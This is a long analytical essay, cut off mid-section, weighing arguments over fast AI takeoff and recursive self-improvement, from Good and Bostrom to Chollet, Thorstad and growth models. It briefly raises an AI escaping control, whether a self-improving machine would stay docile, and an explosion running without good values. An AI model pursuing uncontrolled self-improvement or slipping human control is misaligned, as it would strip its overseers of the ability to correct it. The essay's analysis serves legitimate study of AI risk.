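# Does a fast intelligence explosion depend on "magic" assumptions about building superintelligence and making it wise?

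## The fast takeoff scenario and the charge that it relies on magic

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, each step making the next easier or faster, until they far exceed human ability. Writers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. A fast takeoff is a short transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Some writers mean days by "short" and others mean years.

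Critics often complain that defenders of the fast takeoff scenario skip the hard parts by assuming that someone will build a machine good enough to start a loop of self-improvement, that the loop will keep going, and that the machine will acquire sound judgement and decent aims along the way. Different critics have pressed different parts of this complaint. Both sides often use the word "magic", and its meaning varies.

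### Good's argument and the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's long defence of the idea, still takes it as the basic one. It runs to a few sentences. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
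2. People will build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
5. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" follows that leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

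Step 1 is a definition, and hardly anyone disputes step 3. The engineering starts at step 2, as Good knew. He thought people would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. To "take more of the magic out of the brain", he offered a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. It didn't, which suggests that he underestimated the difficulty of step 2 but has little bearing on step 5.

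Step 4 is open to doubt because Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but large organisations design modern computers. A machine that outperforms every individual engineer might still design worse computers than a company of ten thousand. Even if it designs better ones, step 4 delivers only one round of improvement. Step 5 needs the rounds to continue without shrinking too much or taking too long, and here Good writes "unquestionably" without giving a reason. The proviso about docility in step 6 also requires engineering, though of a different kind, because somebody has to make the machine willing to help.

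Good's machine starts out better than every human at every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less capable starting point. He used the term "seed AI" for the first system able to start the loop of self-improvement, which may begin far below human level. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, describes a program of perhaps minimal intelligence that rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reasons at least as well as a human. According to the entry, success depends on "adequate starting conditions". Most of the engineering work lies in creating those conditions.

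Starting with a less capable AI makes step 2 easier, but the AI then has further to improve. Around 2002 Yudkowsky described this improvement in stages. At first the AI can do no more to its own code than an optimising compiler, which rewrites a program to run faster without otherwise changing its behaviour, and human programmers do nearly all the work. Later the AI finds real improvements, but only the programmers' contributions are big enough to open up new ones. Only after that might the AI's own improvements reveal enough further ones to keep the process going. He compared this to climbing a ladder, where the question is whether the view from one rung shows enough opportunities to reach the next. He wrote that he had no idea where on the ladder open-ended improvement begins, or how fast progress would be from there, and he warned that recursive self-improvement is a consequence of having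 a seed AI, not an easy way to get one. So it would be unfair to accuse him of overlooking the construction problem, although recognising it doesn't solve it.

He also showed, in 2008, that a self-improvement loop can produce little total improvement. If an optimising compiler makes its own code 20% faster, it can do 20% more optimising in the same running time. A second pass then brings the total gain to 24% and a third to 24.8%, but the total never exceeds 25%, because each gain is a fifth of the one before. EURISKO, a 1980s program that could revise its own rules of thumb, also stalled. Whether a loop explodes depends on the size of that fraction, which Good's six steps do not determine.

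The picture of a program editing its own source code is dated. Companies now train large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. The loop people have in mind is AI taking over the research and development behind the next model, as the philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. This requires engineering an AI that can run a research programme, which is a different task from understanding its own code.

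### How fast is fast?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long a human-level machine takes to become radically superintelligent. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom expects the effort to climb steeply after "crossover", the point past which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thinks the difficulty will probably fall, and he concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

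Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, rebuilt this argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Three of the steps are assumptions she had to add because the chapter does not state them. The first is that the ratio of effort to difficulty stays high in the run-up to crossover. The second is that a high ratio either produces explosive growth by itself or means that crossover is near. The third is that difficulty does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. Grace did not think the argument held, and she gave an example of how far from crossover a successful company can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend half a percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of that time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last, so growth would take a long time to take off.

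Other writers define takeoff speeds differently. In a table of assumptions in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a slow takeoff as one in which AI needs months or years to get past the human level, and a hard takeoff as one in which it reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. He thought an "ultrarapid" takeoff was most likely. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* counts a takeoff of minutes, days or months as hard, and many recent writers call a takeoff of months or even a few years fast. A takeoff lasting eight months would therefore be slow by Yudkowsky's definition, moderate by Bostrom's and hard by LessWrong's.

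An objection to one version of fast takeoff may not apply to another. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on Bostrom's book, calls it "simply absurd" that AI research could go from clearly sub-human to obviously superhuman results in days or hours, since scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. That objection is reasonable against Bostrom's fast takeoff, but much weaker against a takeoff of three years, which leaves time for experiments, new data centres and several generations of models. Likewise, a good case for a three-year takeoff does not support one that takes a few days.

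### Three things people mean by magic

The best-known version of the charge comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who formerly headed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded the company iRobot. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he counts "imagining magic" among the seven. He asks the reader to imagine bringing Isaac Newton to the present and handing him an iPhone. Newton sees it glow, play church music and show him his own annotated *Principia*. He could not explain how it works, so he could not tell what it is unable to do. He might assume that it works forever, as a prism does, because he knows nothing of batteries. Since it gives light without fire, he might also think it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks that people who talk about artificial general intelligence are in Newton's position. Nobody knows how to build it or what its properties would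 be, he says, and people end up describing its power as unlimited. When he expresses doubt, they tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be. He replies that this is no argument, because no observation could refute a claim about a technology with no stated limits.

Brooks seems right about how people argue, but his point is weaker as evidence about takeoff speed, because Newton's ignorance would lead him to err in both directions. He would overrate the battery, and he would surely underrate the device too, since nothing in his physics suggests that one could use it to talk to somebody in Australia. Not knowing a technology's limits is a reason for wide uncertainty, and slow progress is only one of the possibilities. Brooks also wrote in 2017, when researchers had no system they could plausibly test for general ability. They now measure such systems constantly, so a critic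 can no longer dismiss the whole argument by saying that "its properties are completely unknown", and has to say which step lacks support.

Yudkowsky uses the same word for something he believes in. In 2008 he listed reasons to expect sudden jumps in a self-improving AI's ability, ending with magic, by which he meant solutions that a smarter mind would find and that we cannot foresee. A gun is magic to a wolf in this sense, and Victorians asked about the future would have described flying machines and gigantic engines, but hardly any would have thought of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote that if a mind more creative than his own set out to improve itself, he should expect it to surprise him, perhaps with jumps larger than any he could picture. Good had similarly asked who he was to guess the principles on which ultraintelligent machines would design their successors. François Chollet, an AI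 researcher then at Google, later complained that believers in the explosion treat intelligence as a superpower with "almost supernatural" effects. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the point of view of 1517.

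This is a fair reply to anyone who reasons "I can't see how it would do that, so it can't", but it does not answer Brooks. Even if we should expect a surprise, we still don't know how large it would be or when it would come. The Victorians' descendants needed about a century to produce theirs, and the changes between 1517 and 2017 took all of humanity five centuries. We can't infer from either comparison how much one machine could do in a weekend, or a million copies of it in a year. Progress can also be surprisingly slow. Brooks points out that people overestimated AI in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and Good's missed date is an example. Yudkowsky's reasoning also starts from a mind smarter than ours that has already been built and is working on itself, so it cannot support the steps that are supposed to lead to such a mind.

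Brooks and Yudkowsky both use the alchemists' goal of turning lead into gold as an example. Brooks suggests that Newton might foolishly expect a phone to do this. Yudkowsky cites it as something once thought impossible that people achieved in the twentieth century. Both are right, because physicists can turn one element into another, in minute amounts and at enormous expense, but no phone does it. Someone who knew only that the future would be astonishing could not have predicted either fact.

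Yudkowsky also uses "magic" in a humbler sense. In the essay *Say Not "Complexity"*, on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls asking a student how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. The student said that it would need "complexity" to do various things. Yudkowsky objected that the word felt like an explanation but explained nothing. The two of them later made it a habit to say "magic" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, as in "X magically does Y". He preferred "magic" to "complexity" or "emergence" because it reminded them of the work still to do, while the other words hide the gap in understanding. Acknowledging every such gap is a demanding standard, and one can apply it to the fast takeoff argument without sharing any of Brooks's scepticism about AI in general.

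### Building and wisdom

Some of the gaps concern building superintelligence, and others concern making it wise. People use "wisdom" loosely to cover both research judgement and good values. Research judgement is the ability to choose good problems, notice dead ends and weigh evidence. Good values are the aims and restraints that people would endorse on reflection. People often have one without the other, as when a brilliant chemist is dishonest.

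In his early work *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments" as a way to get both superintelligence and wisdom. A seed AI would solve a problem, then solve it again with some of its knowledge suppressed or with errors planted in its reasoning. He hoped it would discover general habits of thought that would have led to the answer despite the handicap. To test its values, the AI would examine a simulated version of itself that had been fed ethical misinformation, offered tempting cases where the end justifies the means, and given "an instinct to kill and destroy", to see whether it stayed friendly. Yudkowsky thought that simply running such an altered copy would be "vastly unsafe" and was not sure how to get around the danger. He also claimed that tournaments would keep the cycle of self-improvement from petering out, but he attributed this claim to his intuition.

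The objection as a whole then has two halves. The building half is that nobody has shown how to construct a system able to start the loop, or why each round should yield enough to power the next. In scholarly form this is the thesis of David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*: the philosopher argues that the hypothesis "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". The wisdom half is that nobody has shown how the first self-improving system would come by research judgement good enough to keep the loop going, or good values sturdy enough to survive it. It is no use replying that a superintelligence would be wise. The loop needs the judgement before there is a superintelligence to supply it, and Good's proviso goes round in the same circle, since people are to learn how to control the machine from a machine that is already under enough control to tell them. (An explosion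 might of course run perfectly well without good values, and be worse for it.)

"Magic" is too easy an insult to be of much use without a definition. Call a step in an argument a magic assumption if the argument needs the step and its defenders supply none of the following:

- a mechanism, meaning an account of what does the work at that step;
- a measurable quantity, such as a rate, a cost or a length of time;
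- evidence that could count against it, meaning some result that would lead a reasonable defender to give the step up or trust it less.

Whether a step passes this test does not settle whether it is true. Good's step 5 does badly because he says who will design the later machines but gives no figure for how much each design gains, and no result that would show the process stalling. The wisdom tournaments do somewhat better because they are a procedure that somebody could try and see fail, though they also come without a number. Ord's treatment does better still. Much of it depends on generation time, which is how long one cycle of improvement takes. He shows that if this time stays fixed, growth cannot become infinite in a finite period, however quickly the improvements grow. If it shrinks towards zero, even improvements of constant size can make growth infinite in a finite period. Anyone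 with access to an AI company's records can check how long the company takes to design, train and test a model, and whether that time is getting shorter.

Sceptics have to meet the same standard. Brooks predicts that superintelligence will not arrive suddenly, because many lesser machines will come first, including some "really grumpy" ones, and people will adapt as they go. The forecast sounds sensible, but he does not say how quickly this would happen or what evidence would show that the line of lesser machines is short.

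## Arguments over whether self-improvement has a missing step

Most sceptics say only that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not made their case, but François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that it cannot happen. He argued that intelligence always depends on a situation, which includes a body with particular senses, an upbringing, and a culture that stores most of what anybody knows. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, and he noted that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. He concluded that nobody can raise a mind's intelligence without limit by tuning the brain alone, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt achieves nothing if the rest of the line stays the same.

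### The coin and the octopus

Part of Chollet's case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in computer science that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet inferred that there is no general intelligence, only skill at particular problems. Yudkowsky answered, in the reply that MIRI published, that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and that nearly all of those worlds lack patterns, unlike ours.

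Suppose you know nothing about a coin, so that for all you know it might land heads with any frequency between 0 and 1. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next flip is heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the estimated probability of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, about two thirds, and after a thousand heads in a row it is 1001/1002.

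Someone who thinks every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely will still put the odds of the next flip at fifty-fifty after a thousand heads, because a thousand heads and then a tail is exactly as probable as a thousand and one heads. The theorem describes this person's world, where nobody can learn anything. In a world where coins have biases, Laplace's rule quickly gets close to the right probability. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time and the first dozen flips include nine heads, the rule gives a 71% chance of heads on the next flip. If the first 200 include 146 heads, it gives 72.8%. With a fair coin, it settles near 50% and loses very little accuracy along the way.

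Some learners are also more general than others. If a coin keeps repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every flip. "More general intelligence" is therefore meaningful in a world with patterns, and Chollet's appeal to the theorem fails.

His point about experience still holds in a weaker form, since even the best learner has to see some flips. Yudkowsky accepts this but rightly objects to moving from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows everything down". However, the coin example gives no reason to think the amount is small, either. Finding out how much experience an AI needs to do AI research, and how fast it can get it, requires measurement.

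Chollet also argued that no single mind will build an AI greater than itself, because that takes a civilisation, with its billions of brains, its books and computers, and its centuries of accumulated work, and that an AI will be one more contributor. Yudkowsky pointed out that if no single agent could ever get much further than civilisation on any problem, Deep Blue could not have beaten the world's best chess player. He added that Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Human brains evidently do not combine very well. These examples refute the general principle, and Yudkowsky fairly asks what makes AI research a special case. One obvious candidate is slow feedback. A research team may have to train a large model to learn whether a new idea works, whereas a chess program can play itself and find out within minutes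 which version won.

The two also disagreed about whether brains are a bottleneck in AI design. Chollet wrote that they had never been a significant one. Yudkowsky imagined running AI researchers a thousand times faster while leaving their computers as they are, and guessed that progress might speed up fifty-fold. He offered no data for the number, but he expected very fast progress even though he assumed that bottlenecks would remove 95% of the gain.

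Yudkowsky is least convincing on the record of science. Chollet observed that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, despite the feedback from better tools and more knowledge. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history, but he blamed bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot" and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. He may be right, but he didn't say how much of the slowdown comes from bureaucracy. If it comes instead from physics getting harder, an AI physicist would face it too. He also cited world GDP as a feedback loop that has kept growing exponentially. That refutes Chollet's claim that no such loop can do so in practice, but an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

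### Is Bostrom's argument circular?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a different complaint. Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff, on this view, are "fundamentally circular": each is plausible only to someone who already assumes that some key part of the process will be fast. The natural place to test this is his ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote it as an equation:

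dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort) and R is recalcitrance (the difficulty). Let the effort have two parts, a fixed amount from human researchers and an amount from the system itself that grows in proportion to I. The outcome then depends on what happens to R:

- If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If R rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate levels off, and intelligence ends up growing in a straight line.
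- If R falls as 1/I, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

An equation that allows all of these futures does not assume speed. The speed has to come from a claim about R, and Bostrom took his from history. He supposed that a system's capacity had been doubling every 18 months, roughly in line with the past record of hardware and software, and that human effort had stayed about constant. Under those conditions each extra unit of capacity must be getting cheaper, and R must be falling as 1/I. Set I = 1 at crossover and let the system at that moment contribute as much effort as the humans do. The equation becomes

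dI/dt = kI(1 + I), with k = (ln 2)/18 per month

The 1 in the brackets represents human effort, and the I represents the system's own. Without the system's contribution, intelligence would keep doubling every 18 months. With it, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom's argument is not circular, because he starts from a historical rate that a critic can check, then adds a new source of effort to get a faster rate. Thorstad checked the historical premise and thinks both parts of it are wrong, since computers have not doubled in intelligence every 18 months and the effort that went into improving them was nowhere near constant. Even if the premise were right, the calculation would give a takeoff of a year and a half, which is moderate by Bostrom's own definition, and would not support a takeoff of days.

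The charge is stronger against the scenarios that Bostrom adds to make low recalcitrance plausible. In one, an AI has a subsystem that improves rapidly but contributes nothing to overall performance until it passes some threshold. The threshold could make a change look sudden from outside, but afterwards the AI improves only as fast as the subsystem does, and Bostrom simply stipulates that this is fast. In another, AI falls short of human level for want of a single key insight, and leaps far past it once someone has that insight. This is possible, but Bostrom gave no reason to think that such an insight exists. Thorstad describes this scenario as restating the core hope of the explosion.

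Two more scenarios involve an "overhang", a stock of some resource that a new AI could suddenly draw on. In the first, the resource is text, and an AI that had read very little might quickly read a whole library. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that the important delay is the time between one version of an AI and the next, more capable one, and that reading speed has little effect on it. Thorstad adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress and is not superintelligent. Companies also now train their models on enormous amounts of text from the start, so most of this overhang has gone. In the second scenario, the resource is unused hardware. The essay argues that researchers with a promising design probably wouldn't leave computers idle for years. That is sensible, but a company that has just finished training a model has the machines to run a great many copies of it.

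Bostrom suggests that the distance in intelligence between a very dull person and Einstein, which looks vast to us, may be tiny on the full scale of possible minds. The essay objects that we can't infer from the size of a gap how long it takes to cross. One reader answered that any sensible measure of distance should be related to the time needed to cross it, which seems right. Bostrom's suggestion is therefore weak but non-circular evidence that the crossing would be fast.

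### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he doubts there will be a sustained period of accelerating growth that lasts until machines exceed people in intelligence by about as much as people exceed mice. He called the growth assumptions behind this scenario "implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The later claim is more modest and easier to defend, since an assumption can lack support and still be true.

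Thorstad begins by arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that growth of this kind is extraordinary. Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve on which it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good warning against extending curves, but weaker claims need less evidence. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a direct reply to critics such as Thorstad, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. In a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*,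 the speaker similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but thinks it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's argument from extraordinary claims has much less force against this more modest claim.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers and money while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would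 not help, because ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

The premise is sound, and many people who expect an explosion build it into their models, but it does not settle the matter, as his own example shows. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold, each doubling of the transistor count took eighteen times as much effort at the end of the period as at the start. Over the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold. If research effort had grown in step with the number of transistors, it would have grown far more than the difficulty did, and the doublings would have kept speeding up. Transistors didn't do that research, but in an intelligence explosion they would, and the outcome would depend heavily on how much research each extra transistor makes possible.

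Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, so additional computing power yields smaller and smaller gains. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance in each field improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

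This is Thorstad's most important premise, and it depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are ranked by Elo rating, which is logarithmic: each 400-point lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years shows linear progress in rating but exponential progress in odds, and neither scale is the true measure of chess intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini ask whether intelligence has the mathematical structure that such comparisons need. Perhaps we can only rank minds, and can't say that one is 1.5 times as intelligent as another. They raise this as a problem for believers in an intelligence explosion who talk of proportional increases, but it is equally a problem for Thorstad, because "slower than linear" also means nothing without a unit.

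One way to avoid this problem is to measure the amount of research instead of intelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. A commenter objected that doubling the computing power does not make a chatbot's answers twice as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on different tasks in parallel, not on the same answer, and asked readers to imagine Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. The company could copy her or hire more people. Copies would lack fresh ideas and training at first but could acquire them, whereas each new hire comes from a shrinking pool and is likely to be worse than the last. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company of only Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into everything. Both points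 seem right for different numbers of copies. A thought experiment can't show where the returns drop off, but a company could test this by running ten copies, then a hundred, and comparing the results.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can speed up and one tenth cannot, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, however fast the nine tenths become. The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. In the body of his paper, Thorstad says that a bottleneck will slow growth, but in the summary he says that a single bottleneck is enough to "halt" an explosion, which he has not argued for. The effect depends on how large the part that cannot speed up is and whether it can be worked around, and he estimates neither.

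Physical constraints are a similar case. Thorstad notes that transistors are approaching the size of atoms, that dense chips overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions. Growth can't continue forever in a finite universe. Yudkowsky answers such arguments by saying that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but a fireproof suit still won't protect you from one. A limit slows a takeoff only if it lies below superintelligence or close to current capabilities. Thorstad's evidence concerns one way of making chips, and he does not show that the limits of AI are near.

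Thorstad's case against Chalmers's defence is stronger. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", on which a machine that becomes, say, 10% more intelligent also becomes about 10% better at designing other intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was only a little better at design than the average person yet helped to produce the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. As Thorstad says, this is a single observation from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably cleverer than he was and designed no computers.

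Bales and colleagues have some sympathy for the thesis. They point out that the link between intelligence and design can be indirect, since a system that is 10% better might simply give human engineers ideas for improving a different one. Each improvement may also take years of trial and error, and the link only has to hold for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence. These allowances make the thesis more believable, but if each round takes years, the explosion that may follow would not be a fast takeoff.

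### Data, hardware and slow experience

Benthall looked for the missing step in a narrower place. A system that wants to become more intelligent has to become better at prediction, he reasoned, and there are four ways to do that:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than perfect.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from a better prior, meaning its expectations before it sees any evidence. But a prior is by definition whatever the system has not learned, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
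- It can get better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

A program that only rewrites its own algorithms will soon run out of improvements, and further progress then depends on hardware and data. If both get more expensive as the system improves, there may be no explosion.

Benthall admits that this is not decisive. The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but he does not say how far present systems fall short of them. His point about priors holds for an idealised reasoner for which everything it learns counts as data. When engineers use past experiments to choose a better design for the next model, they are in effect giving it a better prior. In Benthall's terms they are using data, and he lists the difficulty of getting data as "unknown". The argument works well against the old picture of an isolated program editing its own source code, but less well against an AI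 that runs a company's research, because the company buys the hardware and the AI can order the experiments.

Greater intelligence does not remove the need for data, however. Nobody can learn that a coin lands heads 73% of the time without flipping it many times, and thinking harder does not speed up the flips. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later worked on theories of the brain, is among those who think expertise takes slow experience for much the same reason. If they are right, a newly built superintelligence would still need time to learn from experience before it became an expert.

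Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, tested this idea against research on human experts. He found that expertise consists mainly of pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter recognizes a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. In unfamiliar situations, experts rely on mental simulation. A firefighter working out how to lift somebody from an awkward spot will imagine attaching the harness in different places and consider where it would put dangerous force on the body. People develop both skills through practice, but only if they find out how they did. Weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists become good at their jobs, but clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't improve much, however long their careers, because their cases vary and they may never learn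 whether they were right. Becoming an expert therefore requires a large number of clear results, which take people years to collect.

Sotala's evidence on simulation comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best amateurs, or "superforecasters", mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects. The organisers used a scale on which 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 against 0.37 for the other participants, and by the end of the second they had reached 0.07. They were as accurate 300 days ahead as the others were at 100. Since people can handle only about three causal factors in a mental simulation, Sotala argued that an AI that could handle many more, and follow several lines of inquiry at once, might predict far better from the same experience. Writing the software for this would mostly involve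 mathematics and programming, where feedback is quick. His forecast that AI might become superhuman at mathematics by combining learned intuition with programs that check proofs has held up well.

One of Sotala's own examples counts against his argument. An economist used three variables to predict what would happen when Poland moved to a market economy. His predictions were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. Sotala remarks that adding the government's caution to the model might have improved the next forecast considerably. But the economist learned about that caution by waiting to see what Poland did, and even a simulation with ten thousand variables can leave it out.

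Sotala concluded that we know of no serious lower limit on how long an AI would need to reach superhuman ability, and that days or weeks remain plausible. But the lack of a known limit is no more reason to expect days than decades. He does refute the general claim that expertise has to develop slowly. It can develop quickly wherever results are quick and clear, but not elsewhere. AI research includes both kinds of work. A programmer finds out in minutes whether code runs faster, while a research director may wait years to learn whether a line of work deserved its computing power.

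### Open measurements and missing mechanisms

Several of the disputed steps are now empirical questions:

- how quickly the effort behind each further gain in AI is rising, compared with the effort that AI itself adds;
- how much more research a thousand copies of an AI researcher can do than ten;
- how many experiments a better model takes, and how long each one lasts;
- what fraction of AI research cannot be sped up.

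Other steps still lack a mechanism. Nobody has described the single insight that would take an AI from below human level to far above it, or shown that a unified agent would avoid whatever slowed human science. The proportionality thesis has no unit of measurement, and there is no evidence that it holds over many rounds of self-improvement. These writers also don't explain how an AI would acquire good research judgement on questions whose answers take years to arrive.

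The sceptics' arguments also have gaps. Chollet never explained why an AI, or a large group of them, could not build better AI as groups of people do. Thorstad and Benthall both argue that self-improvement has a ceiling, but neither says how high it is.

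## What growth models require for an explosion

Bostrom's equation, in Benthall's form, lets the difficulty of improving a system rise or fall in any way. Economists who study ordinary research use a more specific equation, with two exponents they can try to estimate from historical records. If AI research follows that equation, whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on which exponent is larger.

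### The basic loop

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth, and Ord applies it to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of existing software, which in practice means its efficiency: how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns:

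- λ (lambda) measures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage growth has halved by the time the software is four times as good.

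With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, growth slows down. AI researchers change this, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them. Ord writes this as L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting it into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if the two are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above zero. To rule out an accelerating loop, he would have to show that β is at least as large as λ.

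Two different quantities in this literature are called r. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses it for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Both quantities equal 1 at the threshold, but elsewhere they differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. It is safest to call Ord's quantity "the exponent" and keep r for the ratio.

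Small differences in the exponent greatly change how long growth takes. Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With an exponent of exactly 1, every doubling takes six months, so all ten take five years. With an exponent of 1.3, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about four weeks and all ten take about 28 months. With an exponent of 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, so the tenth takes more than three years and all ten take just over 15 years.

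A fast takeoff could also happen without an accelerating loop, if automation suddenly added a large amount of research labour. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large the new workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

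Suppose automation multiplies research labour by a thousand, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8. The exponent is 0.7, as in the slow case above, so the loop slows from the start. But the extra labour initially makes research about 32 times as fast, and the ten doublings that would have taken 15 years now take less than six months. A loop below the threshold can therefore still produce a fast takeoff if the labour arrives all at once and nothing else is scarce, though both conditions are open to doubt.

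### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter generations

When the exponent is above 1, the equation makes A infinite after a finite time, which is 32 months in the example with an exponent of 1.3. Nobody expects this to happen in reality, and Ord shows that the equation gives this result only because it treats feedback as continuous. Real feedback happens in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the howl builds up in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the room each time. In AI research, a step may take months.

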